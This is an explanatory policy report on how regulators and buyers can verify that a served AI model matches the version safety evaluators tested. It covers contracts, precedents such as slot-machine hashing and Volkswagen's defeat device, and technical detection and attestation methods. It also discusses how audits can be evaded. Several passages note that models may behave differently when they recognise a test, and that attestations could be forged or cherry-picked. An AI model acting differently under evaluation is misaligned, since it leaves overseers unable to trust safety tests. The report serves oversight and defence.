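The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement lets the company update its services periodically. If an update "materially reduces" their functionality, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to terminate the agreement on 30 days' notice. An update that makes a model better at hacking, or less likely to refuse harmful requests, doesn't obviously reduce functionality. OpenAI may therefore not have to email customers about the changes that would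 most worry a safety regulator.

The customer has a better argument under the warranty that the services will match OpenAI's documentation "in all material respects". The documentation includes material that OpenAI publishes, which probably covers the snapshot promise. If OpenAI secretly replaced a snapshot, the customer could demand a correction, terminate the agreement if OpenAI didn't fix the breach within 30 days, and seek damages in arbitration.

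The agreement limits those damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months and generally excludes lost profits. A company that pays $20,000 a month could recover at most $240,000, even if the replacement model ruined a product worth millions. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A deliberate and concealed swap might qualify, but the customer would have to prove it. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI business terms have the same twelve-month cap and five-day window.

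Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in a July 2025 version for US government buyers, come closer to connecting the tests with the product. Anthropic warrants that its services "are intended to operate in accordance with" the applicable model card, which describes the model and reports test results. A customer could argue that a model with much weaker safeguards than the card describes breaches this warranty. Anthropic could reply that the warranty covers only how it intended the services to operate. Anthropic also controls the web page where the cards appear and could change them, so a careful buyer would attach a copy of the card to the contract.

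### Why a regulator can't use the promise

Regulators are not parties to these contracts, and OpenAI's agreement expressly denies rights to third parties. If customers received a different model from the one an institute tested, neither the institute nor a person harmed by the changed model could sue under the agreement. An official could still treat a false promise about a snapshot as a misleading statement under the consumer laws discussed earlier, but would need evidence that the model had changed.

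The customer's contract provides little evidence of which model is running. OpenAI gives customers an independent audit report at most once a year, and the audit covers security policies and controls, not which weights are running. OpenAI also prohibits customers from trying to discover the "underlying components" of the service. Ordinary evaluation is presumably allowed, but customers might worry that this clause covers tests designed to identify the model behind the API. A regulator with the necessary powers could obtain the customer's logs, but these normally record a model's name, not its hash.

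Customers can also agree to a change that a regulator would oppose. If a bank accepts a cheaper model that refuses requests less often, no one else can enforce the bank's contract on the public's behalf.

### What the US government has agreed so far

A government that buys a model becomes a party to the contract. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies can use. It also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI systems.

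On 18 March, NIST announced that CAISI had signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA (*CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). CAISI will help GSA and other agencies develop ways to evaluate models on USAi, including guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. MeriTalk adds that CAISI will select benchmarks and do hands-on testing. NIST's announcement doesn't mention any duty for vendors to serve the version that CAISI or an agency tested. However, an agency that used the measurement tools to repeat the same tests every month might notice a change that the vendor hadn't disclosed.

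OpenAI's federal terms, which GSA approved on 30 April 2026, go further than its ordinary business agreement. A "material reduction" in the services takes effect for the government only after an authorised official expressly consents. Neither the EU's Code nor the three state laws give anyone this right of approval. The right covers only reductions, so an update that makes the model more capable needs no consent. A weaker filter might count as a reduction if the agency had bought the service partly for its filters.

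GSA has also been drafting a standard clause for AI contracts. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), instructed contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *AI for Government* (2026) reports that the draft covered change management and performance standards, and would have overridden conflicting terms in a vendor's contract. The government could also have run automated assessments with its own benchmarks at any time, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. An agency could therefore have retested a model whenever it suspected a change.

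GSA delayed the clause and published a revised version for comment on 17 June. Holland & Knight (2026) expects the final clause to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts. The clause's new title refers only to safeguarding data within large language models, but Venable (2026) still expects substantial obligations. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties. The revision also requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it terminates a contract for cause. A vendor might claim that its training records are trade secrets, but it could hardly say the same of a hash, which reveals nothing about how the model works.

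The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, the date of *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. The comments came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government.

### Creating an identity duty by purchase

An agency could create an identity duty by contract, without new legislation. The vendor would give the agency the hash of the weights that CAISI tested, promise to serve only those weights, and list the tools, filters and reasoning budget that go with them. Any change except an urgent repair would require notice and a new test. A British department could ask for the same terms, even though AISI has no statutory power to demand them.

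A duty to serve the tested model would have more force in a government contract than in an ordinary customer's contract. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. If an agency pays $2 million for a model, the vendor knowingly serves a different one, and a court finds that the substitute was worth 10% less, the loss is $200,000 and triple damages are $600,000. The government would have to show that the exact version was material to its decision to pay, which is much easier if the contract identifies the model by its hash.

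The duty would mainly protect the agencies that buy the model. OpenAI's federal customers can use a separate environment that meets the government's security rules, and OpenAI warns that new features may arrive there late. A vendor could therefore keep the tested version running for the government while serving a newer one to the public. The public would benefit only if the vendor found it cheaper to run one version for everybody, or if the government bought only from companies that made the same promise to all their users. Such a requirement would probably face legal challenges, because it would regulate sales unrelated to the government's own purchase.

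Agencies can buy Anthropic's models through a reseller, Carahsoft, and GSA's March draft defined the contractor as the company that contracts directly with GSA, which may be the reseller rather than the developer. A reseller that promised a fixed version of a model would need a matching promise from the developer, since the reseller can't control or inspect the weights. A developer can refuse to sell on such terms, and an agency that needs a leading model has few alternatives.

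### The five changes under contract

In this version of the running example, the developer sells its model through an API under a single name and has made the same promise about that name that Anthropic makes. It also supplies a federal agency under the terms OpenAI uses for government customers.

| Change in 2027 | Does it break the promise of fixed weights and configuration? | Does it need the agency's consent? |
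|---|---|---|
| 5 April: post-training | Yes | Only if another ability gets materially worse |
| 3 May: quantisation | Probably | If quality falls materially |
| 1 June: system prompt and tools | If default settings count as configuration | Only if brevity removes something the agency needs |
| 1 July: computing budget | If the default budget counts as configuration | No |
| 2 August: routing to a smaller model | Yes, for a tenth of requests | If those answers are materially worse |

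The promise to customers doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of risk, so it covers the April training whether or not that training made the model more dangerous. The agency's right of consent doesn't cover the April training because the training made the model better at programming, which is why the developer wanted it.

The developer could have made all five changes lawfully by giving each new version its own ID and keeping the old one available. Customers who stayed with the original ID would still get the weights released on 1 March, which in this example are the ones the evaluator tested in January. People using the developer's chat app would have moved to the new versions without being asked.

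## How other industries check software against the approved version

An API customer has to take the provider's word that a model's name still refers to the same weights. A gambling inspector in Nevada can check a slot machine's software without relying on the casino, because the machine must produce a hash of its software on demand. Regulators of voting machines, cars and medical devices also approve software that companies later copy and update. Of the rules in these four industries, Nevada's rules for slot games that run on a central server are the closest precedent for AI. But applied to AI, they would delay many useful updates, and a hash check like theirs would not have caught the software that Volkswagen's diesel cars used to cheat on emissions tests.

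### Slot machines

A manufacturer may not distribute a slot machine in Nevada, and a casino may not offer it for play, until the state's regulators have approved it or ordered a field test. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) applies the strictest controls to the *control program*, the software that determines whether a player wins and handles related tasks such as payment and accounting. A manufacturer can change artwork and sound freely unless players need them to understand the game.

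An independent laboratory tests the machine and reports to the regulators under penalty of perjury. The report includes the hash of each relevant file as installed and describes the configuration the laboratory tested. The laboratory must also attest that the source code it reviewed (the program as its developers wrote it) produced materially the same software as the version it tested. Otherwise a manufacturer could show the laboratory compliant code and install a program built from different code.

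The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a machine to check its own programs whenever someone switches it on, resets the game or opens the door. If the check fails, nobody can play until an operator intervenes. Inspectors can also request a check through the Game Authentication Terminal (GAT) standard, which *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (Toms, 2023) recommends to regulators for verifying gaming software. The machine must offer a keyed hash, which depends on the file and a number supplied with the request. If the inspector chooses a new number each time, the machine can't reuse a stored hash.

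A rigged machine could still run one program and keep a clean copy of the approved one to answer inspectors' checks. Checking the software from outside the machine makes this harder. GLI-11, a standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, requires every machine to allow an outside check. An inspector may, for example, remove the storage device and examine it elsewhere. GLI lists version 3.0 as current, and the Maine Gambling Control Unit's *Beano/Bingo or Associated Equipment Technical Standards* reproduce it in full. Under GLI-11, a machine that fails its own check must stop, refuse money and raise an alarm. It can't restart until its software passes the check or someone repairs or replaces the storage device.

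Nevada law allows inspectors to examine any premises where companies run, make or sell gambling devices, and to seize equipment on the spot (FindLaw, 2025). Anyone who operates an unapproved machine, or one with a significant unapproved modification, faces disciplinary action (Justia, *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes*, 2020). Penalties include fines and the loss of a gaming licence (Justia, *2025 Nevada Revised Statutes*, 2025).

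In Nevada, only a licensed manufacturer with prior written approval may modify a gaming machine. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* typically treat any revision of approved software as a modification, but a manufacturer may replace one component with another that regulators have already approved. In an emergency, the board's chair can approve a change orally to prevent cheating or a malfunction, but the manufacturer must then apply in writing within 15 days. The chair also decides whether a modified machine is different enough to count as a new one. Under the EU's Code of Practice and the AI companies' own frameworks, the developer makes the equivalent decision about an AI model.

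Some slot games depend on a central server, which must check its control programs against the approved versions at least every 24 hours and whenever an inspector asks. It must not run any program that fails. It keeps the results for at least 90 days, along with a log of who changed a program, when and why. Administrator access requires at least two people, so a single employee can't quietly replace a program.

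Other gambling regulators give companies more freedom to update. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* requires outside retesting of an online game only if an update affects fairness. The company and its test house judge which updates do. In Louisiana, *La. Admin. Code tit. 42 § VI-903* lets sports betting companies update their platforms under a certified procedure for managing changes. The state can audit at any time and may require full certification every year, which limits how far a series of small updates can move a platform from the certified version.

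Nevada also checks how games behave. A game that involves skill must calculate its actual payback after every 10,000 plays and shut down if the result differs from the designed figure by more than 4 percentage points three times in a row. If a game designed to pay back 92% of bets records 96.5%, 87.6% and 96.3%, it must stop, even if its hash still matches. A shutdown doesn't prove tampering, because players may have become better at the game.

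### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems after an accredited laboratory has tested them. The federal programme is voluntary, according to the commission's *EAC Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual*, but some states require federal certification by law.

The testing laboratory, rather than the manufacturer, builds the final certified version of a voting system's software. It reviews the source code, obtains outside software such as the operating system from trusted sources, checks those files by hash, and then assembles the program. The Election Assistance Commission calls this a *trusted build*. The laboratory does this after testing, according to the commission's *How Does a Voting System Get Certified by the EAC?*. The commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual* also requires the manufacturer to deposit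 the software in a repository and provide tools for identifying it. Officials can then compare the hashes of installed software with those of the trusted build.

Local election officials do most of this checking. In March 2026 the Election Assistance Commission (2026) reported that every component examined in a review in Benton County, Washington, matched the certified version. The Texas Secretary of State (2022) requires counties to check only a representative sample, with at least one device of each type. That is enough to catch a vendor that installed the wrong version everywhere, but it will probably miss a few altered machines. If three of a county's 300 scanners have been altered, checking one at random has a 1% chance of finding an altered one. The county would have to check 189 scanners for a 95% chance.

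It also matters who runs the check. In an email quoted in Zetter Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem*, Texas officials complained to the manufacturer ES&S that a check by the technician who installed the software "loses one of its major purposes, which is to keep the vendor honest". CITP Blog's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* reports that ES&S's sales contract reserved acceptance testing for the company and voided the warranty if customers did it themselves. The post also argues that ES&S's tool didn't meet a federal requirement that officials be able to check a machine without relying on the software installed on it. An altered program could report the hash of the approved one.

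Voting machines made by the nonprofit VotingWorks sign the software's hash and the current time with a key held in a security chip, then display the result as a code that anyone can scan. A code copied last year would therefore show an old date. But the check described in *Signed Hash Validation* relies on VotingWorks' own website and root certificate, so the public still has to trust the manufacturer to some extent.

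A manufacturer that changes a certified system must submit the change. If the laboratory finds that the change won't materially alter how the system works, and the commission agrees, the manufacturer can skip full testing. The commission can decertify a system modified without approval, but it can't fine the manufacturer. Decertification therefore matters most in states that require certification.

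### Cars

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to vehicles in countries that use *type approval*, where an authority approves a model of car before the manufacturer sells it. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The authority approves both the type of vehicle and the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates. The certificate for those procedures lasts up to three years.

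The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, the software relevant to steering, which Regulation 79 covers, has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers and the data needed to verify them, such as hashes. An inspector can normally read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and look it up in the register.

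Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system. If the update requires the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, the identifier has to change. Otherwise it can stay the same, even though the files are different. The RXSWIN therefore shows which approval the software belongs to, and the register shows the exact version. An AI regulator could likewise let developers fix bugs without changing an approved model's identifier, provided they recorded every version that carried it.

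Drivers also get more information than most chatbot users. The manufacturer must tell them about an update before it runs, including its purpose and any changes to what the car does.

The manufacturer is the first to judge what an update affects. The approval authority can inspect the manufacturer's controls at any time, but normally does so only every three years. It can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer breaks the rules. In the EU, the European Commission can also order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

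### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most flexible rule of the four. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed it to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without asking the FDA again. The EU has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, but for most of those systems no outside body reviews the plan.

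The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the manufacturer describe a limited number of specific changes, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer needs to set acceptance limits for the tests in advance, and the device must keep its intended use.

Suppose a program looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on scans from new hospitals if the new version still finds at least 90% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 12% of healthy patients. The manufacturer can immediately release an update that finds 94% of strokes and wrongly flags 11% of healthy patients. If another update finds 96% but wrongly flags 16%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, even though it finds more strokes.

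A device's label carries an identifier and, for software, normally a version number. The guidance also recommends telling users what has changed. FDA investigators can visit the manufacturer and inspect its records, but they don't routinely compare hashes on hospital computers. If a manufacturer departs from its plan and makes a change that needs new authorisation, it can't legally sell the changed device until it gets that authorisation. The FDA can ask a court to order that the device be seized or its sale stopped.

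Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the law limits gradual drift by requiring them to compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to compare every update with the last version it tested.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

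Checking that a product runs the approved software doesn't help if that software behaves differently during a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

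The cars that Volkswagen sold ran the same software as the cars that regulators tested. An inspector comparing hashes would have found a match, and an RXSWIN would have pointed to a valid approval. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between emissions in tests and on the road by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed one model emitting 15 to 35 times the US limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before admitting the deception. It later admitted that employees had used an update to customers' cars to make the software better at recognising tests.

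Volkswagen broke a US rule about how cars behave, the ban on *defeat devices*, which weaken a car's emissions controls in normal use. US law also requires manufacturers to disclose software that alters those controls. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The EU began requiring road tests for new types of car the same year.

AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if the developer did not intend this. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. A model that refuses a dangerous request because it suspects a test may, with the same weights, answer that request for an ordinary user. A regulator therefore needs both hashes and tests that resemble normal use.

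Nevada requires a slot machine running in a diagnostic or demonstration mode to display that prominently the whole time. AI regulators could similarly require developers to disclose any setting that treats evaluators' requests differently. Honest developers would then reveal such settings, and those who hid them would be easier to punish, but the rule wouldn't reveal whether a model had learned in training to respond differently to evaluators.

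### What carries over to data centres

An inspector can examine a slot machine in a casino or buy a car and take it apart, but a leading AI model usually runs only on servers that its developer controls or rents, so an inspector can't buy a copy to examine. However, a regulator would have to visit only a few companies, whereas thousands of local offices look after America's voting machines. Texas's complaint about ES&S applies strongly here, because a developer's own staff would be the easiest people to ask for a hash.

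A developer may load the same weights onto thousands of servers, so checking one server has the same weakness as checking one scanner. Different chips may need different file formats, in which case a regulator would have to approve several hashes for one model. The August 2025 faults at Anthropic, described earlier, affected particular groups of servers without changing the weights. A useful check would therefore have to cover the serving software and the routing program, and sample servers of every type.

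A regulator can't ask a laboratory to repeat the training run that produced a leading model, because it would cost too much and small differences in how the chips do arithmetic would probably lead to different weights. But the laboratory could do the last steps itself by quantising the tested checkpoint with a fixed procedure and recording the hash of the result. This would link the quantised file to the tested checkpoint without relying on the developer's word.

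Developers also have to keep their weights secret. Laboratories that test gambling and voting machines handle confidential source code, but a stolen copy of a leading AI model could do much more damage than stolen slot machine code. A regulator could keep only the hash and test the weights on the developer's premises. It would then need the developer to preserve the tested weights, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

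The fact that a model's answers vary between runs is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Slot machines also produce random results, and Nevada deals with this by using hashes for the program and statistics for the outcomes. Suppose a tested model refuses 95% of 1,000 harmful requests. If the same model answers them again, the standard error of its refusal rate from chance alone is at most 0.7 percentage points:

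√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007.

A drop to 91% would almost certainly mean that something had changed.

The hardest difference to accommodate is how often AI models are updated. A Nevada field test can last 180 days, while OpenAI moved its chat-latest alias to a new model four times between June and November 2026. Requiring approval for every change would delay fixes as well as new features.

### Why server-run slot games are the closest model

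Nevada's rules for server-run games are the closest match for AI models because they deal with a central copy that a company controls and can change remotely. They combine an approved hash, daily checks, a log of changes and inspection on demand. The voting system's trusted build is a better guarantee of where a program came from, but officials need access to the machines to check it. The car rules rely more on the manufacturer's procedures and registers. The FDA's plans would suit AI's pace of change better than Nevada's approvals would, but they give a regulator no direct way to check which version is running.

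An AI regulator could combine Nevada's checks with the FDA's advance plans. The plans would have to be narrow, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use and no set of tests can cover everything it does. They would work best for changes with limited, measurable effects.

In the running example, the developer could have included quantisation in a plan approved in January, with limits on how far refusals and dangerous capabilities may change. It could then have released the 4-bit version on 3 May if the test results were within those limits. The plan could also have allowed the July computing budget, if the evaluators had tested the model with four times as much reasoning. The smaller model in August would resemble a replacement component, and Nevada allows replacements without a new application if regulators have already approved the component. Regulators had not approved the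 smaller model, so the developer would need approval before sending it any traffic.

The April post-training and the June tools would probably need a new test, because both could add abilities that nobody had measured in January. The June instruction to be brief looks more like a change of artwork, which Nevada leaves to the manufacturer. But a similar instruction in Claude Code, described earlier, made the product perform worse, so an AI regulator shouldn't exempt system prompts just because they seem to affect only style.

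## Technical evidence that the served model is the tested one

An inspector can collect three kinds of evidence to check that a developer still serves the tested model. The model's answers to questions sent through the public interface are the easiest to get. They can reveal a change in behaviour, but they can't prove that the weights are the same. With access to the developer's servers, the inspector can compare the hash of the weights with one recorded during the test, as gambling regulators do with slot machine software. The third kind, attestation, requires the developer to run the model on secure hardware, but it can link each answer to particular weights.

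### Why the same weights give different answers

If an inspector asked the served model a question and got a different answer from the one the tested model gave months earlier, the mismatch would prove very little, because the same weights often produce different answers. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

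Answers still vary at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Batch size affects the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the same question can produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

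*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and gave 80 different answers. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models, and the outputs never matched exactly. Developers can remove much of this variation by making the calculation independent of how requests are batched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. An inspector could then compare outputs exactly, but only if they used the same chips and software as the developer.

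### Comparing many answers at once

An inspector can instead collect many answers from each model and test whether the two collections differ by more than chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, k, by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If P is the reference model and Q the served one, the distance between them is

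MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and E denotes an average. The answers y and y′ come from P, and z and z′ come from Q. If the two models are the same, a pair of answers with one from each model is on average as similar as a pair from a single model, so the distance is zero.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the served model answers with "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". The two reference answers share words at two positions, and so do the two served answers. Across the models, the four possible pairs match at 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, or 1.5 on average. The estimated distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. To test whether chance could explain this distance, the inspector needs far more than four answers. The inspector shuffles the answers between the two models many times and recalculates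 the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Their test had a median *power* of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five open models, so it detected a typical change in about three trials out of four. They also trained one model on programming examples and tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the training more than half the time after 42 training steps. An inspector might therefore notice the April training in the running example even without asking about programming.

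In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial *endpoints*, the addresses through which companies serve particular models. Nine companies ran the endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did. Each audit cost less than $1. The test couldn't establish whether a provider had quantised the model, changed its settings or made a mistake, and a large difference doesn't mean that a model is more dangerous.

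These audits needed a reference copy, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. But outsiders can save answers from the service and compare them with later ones. An institute that collected a few hundred answers from the public version on 1 March could use them as its reference in August. Answers from its January tests would be a poor reference if it had tested a version without safeguards, because that version would answer differently from the public one even if the public one hadn't changed since its release.

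### Quantised copies and partial replacement

Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from the same test. On smaller models, it detected a switch to a quantised copy in fewer than 20% of trials. On larger ones, it did no better than chance when the quantised copy produced only a fifth of the answers. They also trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The probability of each token, which some providers return along with the text, is a much more sensitive signal, but a provider can stop returning it.

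Average test scores are an even weaker guide to partial replacement. Suppose the developer's main model answers 80% of an inspector's questions correctly, and the smaller model that receives 10% of the traffic from August answers 60%. The average falls only to 78%:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%.

The inspector compares a sample of answers from before the change with a sample from after it, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the change. The number of independent questions in each sample has to be about

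n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / (0.80 − 0.78)² ≈ 6,500.

The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the risk of a miss. If the developer sent all its traffic to the smaller model, about 80 questions in each sample would be enough. If it diverted only a tenth of the traffic, the difference in scores would be ten times smaller, and each sample would need roughly 100 times as many questions, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference.

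In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies needed only 200 requests to test for a substitute model, because they judged each answer separately instead of averaging. They ran the advertised model themselves and calculated how improbable each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings, such as a higher temperature, can make all the answers less typical, so the researchers first adjusted for any shift shared by the whole set. They then counted the answers that were still more than three standard deviations from the expected value. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, they detected it in at least 69% of trials in 13 of 16 set-ups. They wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of trials.

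This is a large improvement, but it may not help detect the changes that matter most here. In one set-up, the researchers never detected the substitution of the previous release from the same model family, served from its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. The versions of a model before and after three weeks of extra training are also closely related. The researchers treat a provider's default system prompt as legitimate variation, so the test could miss part of the June change. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so an institute could use it on a closed model only if it still had access to the tested version.

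*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without access to its weights. The method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but after even a slight change to the weights, it usually returns the same one every time. In tests on nine small open models, the method ranked a model with one extra training step as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one 87% of the time. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred because the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

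At those endpoints' prices, hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. A regulator could easily afford to monitor every leading model this way and use the results to decide when to investigate. But the method can't distinguish retraining from a routine software update, and it fails if the provider hides the first token, as some do with models that reason before answering.

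Other researchers have focused on companies that resell access to models. *KBF* (2026) reports a method that caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and flagged none of 16 honest controls. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to another model. But *KBF* compares resellers with the developer's official service, so it can't detect a change the developer makes to that service.

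Any outside test is weaker if the provider can recognise an audit and treat it differently from ordinary use. Even without deception, a test that finds no difference only rules out differences large enough to show up on the chosen prompts. Rare behaviour, such as a failure to refuse one kind of dangerous request, could change without affecting the result.

### Depositing a hash

To deposit a hash, the institute calculates it from the weights it tests, or watches the developer do so, and keeps the result. Months later, an inspector hashes the weights on the developer's servers and compares the result with the deposited hash. With a modern hash function, unlike the two-digit example in the first section, a match leaves no realistic doubt that the files are identical. The calculation is also quick. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights fills 2 terabytes, and a computer that hashes 2 gigabytes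 a second needs about 17 minutes.

A match proves that the tested file is on the server, but not that the file is producing the answers. The inspector must also check that the serving software has loaded it and that users' requests reach it. An inspector with the tested weights can also recompute a sample of the answers users received, using the same random numbers as the provider. When Karvonen and colleagues did this, over 98% of the tokens matched, and they could detect 4-bit quantisation from 300 tokens.

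A hash mismatch shows that something changed but not how much. Separate hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the list of tools and the settings would at least show an inspector which of them had changed. Under a change duty, a new system prompt would then require only a new entry in the record, and the institute could decide whether to test again.

A hash doesn't show how the model performed, so the institute's report has to include the hash alongside the test results. Imamura (2026) writes in *Attestable Audit* that, for secret software in general, a remote checker can confirm only that something with a given hash is running and must trust the developer about what it does.

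### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area designed so that the machine's operator can't read or alter its contents. When the program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that stays in the chip. An inspector can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with that of a program whose source code is public. If that program hashes the model's weights before loading them and includes the result in a signed statement, the inspector learns which weights are in use without visiting the data centre.

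*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to connect a test result with the model served to users. The developer sends its encrypted weights to the sealed area, and the auditor sends the test program and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware signs a record of the score and the hashes of the weights, program and questions, which goes into a public log. When the developer later loads a model for users, the software compares its hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested weights and their score.

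The design also allows for quantisation. The developer makes the smaller copy inside the sealed area, and a signed record links its hash to the original's. *PAL*M* (2026) extends the idea to other changes after training, including fine-tuning. In May, the developer in the running example could use such a record to prove that its 4-bit model came from the tested checkpoint. The record wouldn't show that the two models refuse the same requests, so the evaluator would still have to test the copy.

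Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was far too slow for commercial use. It ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors because the secure hardware they chose didn't support the graphics chips (GPUs) that companies normally use for AI. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000 on an ordinary GPU.

Newer Nvidia GPUs have their own secure mode, which has greatly reduced the overhead of attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an output loss of about 1–3% on well-configured machines, and 30–40% with unmodified software or unfavourable workloads. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and didn't measure startup or attestation time. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100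 under Intel TDX*, tested a single previous-generation GPU and found a larger loss than on the well-configured Blackwell machines. Their two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more text without the secure mode than with it.

A company that needs 10,000 GPUs today would have to add about 300 to make up for a 3% loss, but 1,770 if its loss matched the smaller of Wang and colleagues' two results. Neither study covers a service spread over thousands of GPUs, so it remains uncertain how many more a leading developer would need. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would avoid the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but Imamura considers them impractical for a workload this heavy.

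Security is a bigger problem than cost. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from its sealed area. Imamura notes that these can include the keys that sign attestations, and someone with such a key could forge an attestation about any model. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not currently realistic. This is a problem for regulators because a developer that runs its own data centre has both physical access and a motive to cheat. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, host the machines that issue certificates. The same reasoning applies to the machines that serve users. However, several leading developers have close commercial ties to cloud companies, so a regulator would have to consider whether the host was neutral.

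Attestation also doesn't prevent a developer from choosing which results to show. The developer could test twenty checkpoints and publish the certificate for the best one, or run twenty tests on one checkpoint and publish only those it passed, and every certificate would be genuine. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the certificates should prescribe the tests in advance. If the developer then has to serve the checkpoint with the good result, testing many checkpoints does less harm, because users at least get the version that passed.

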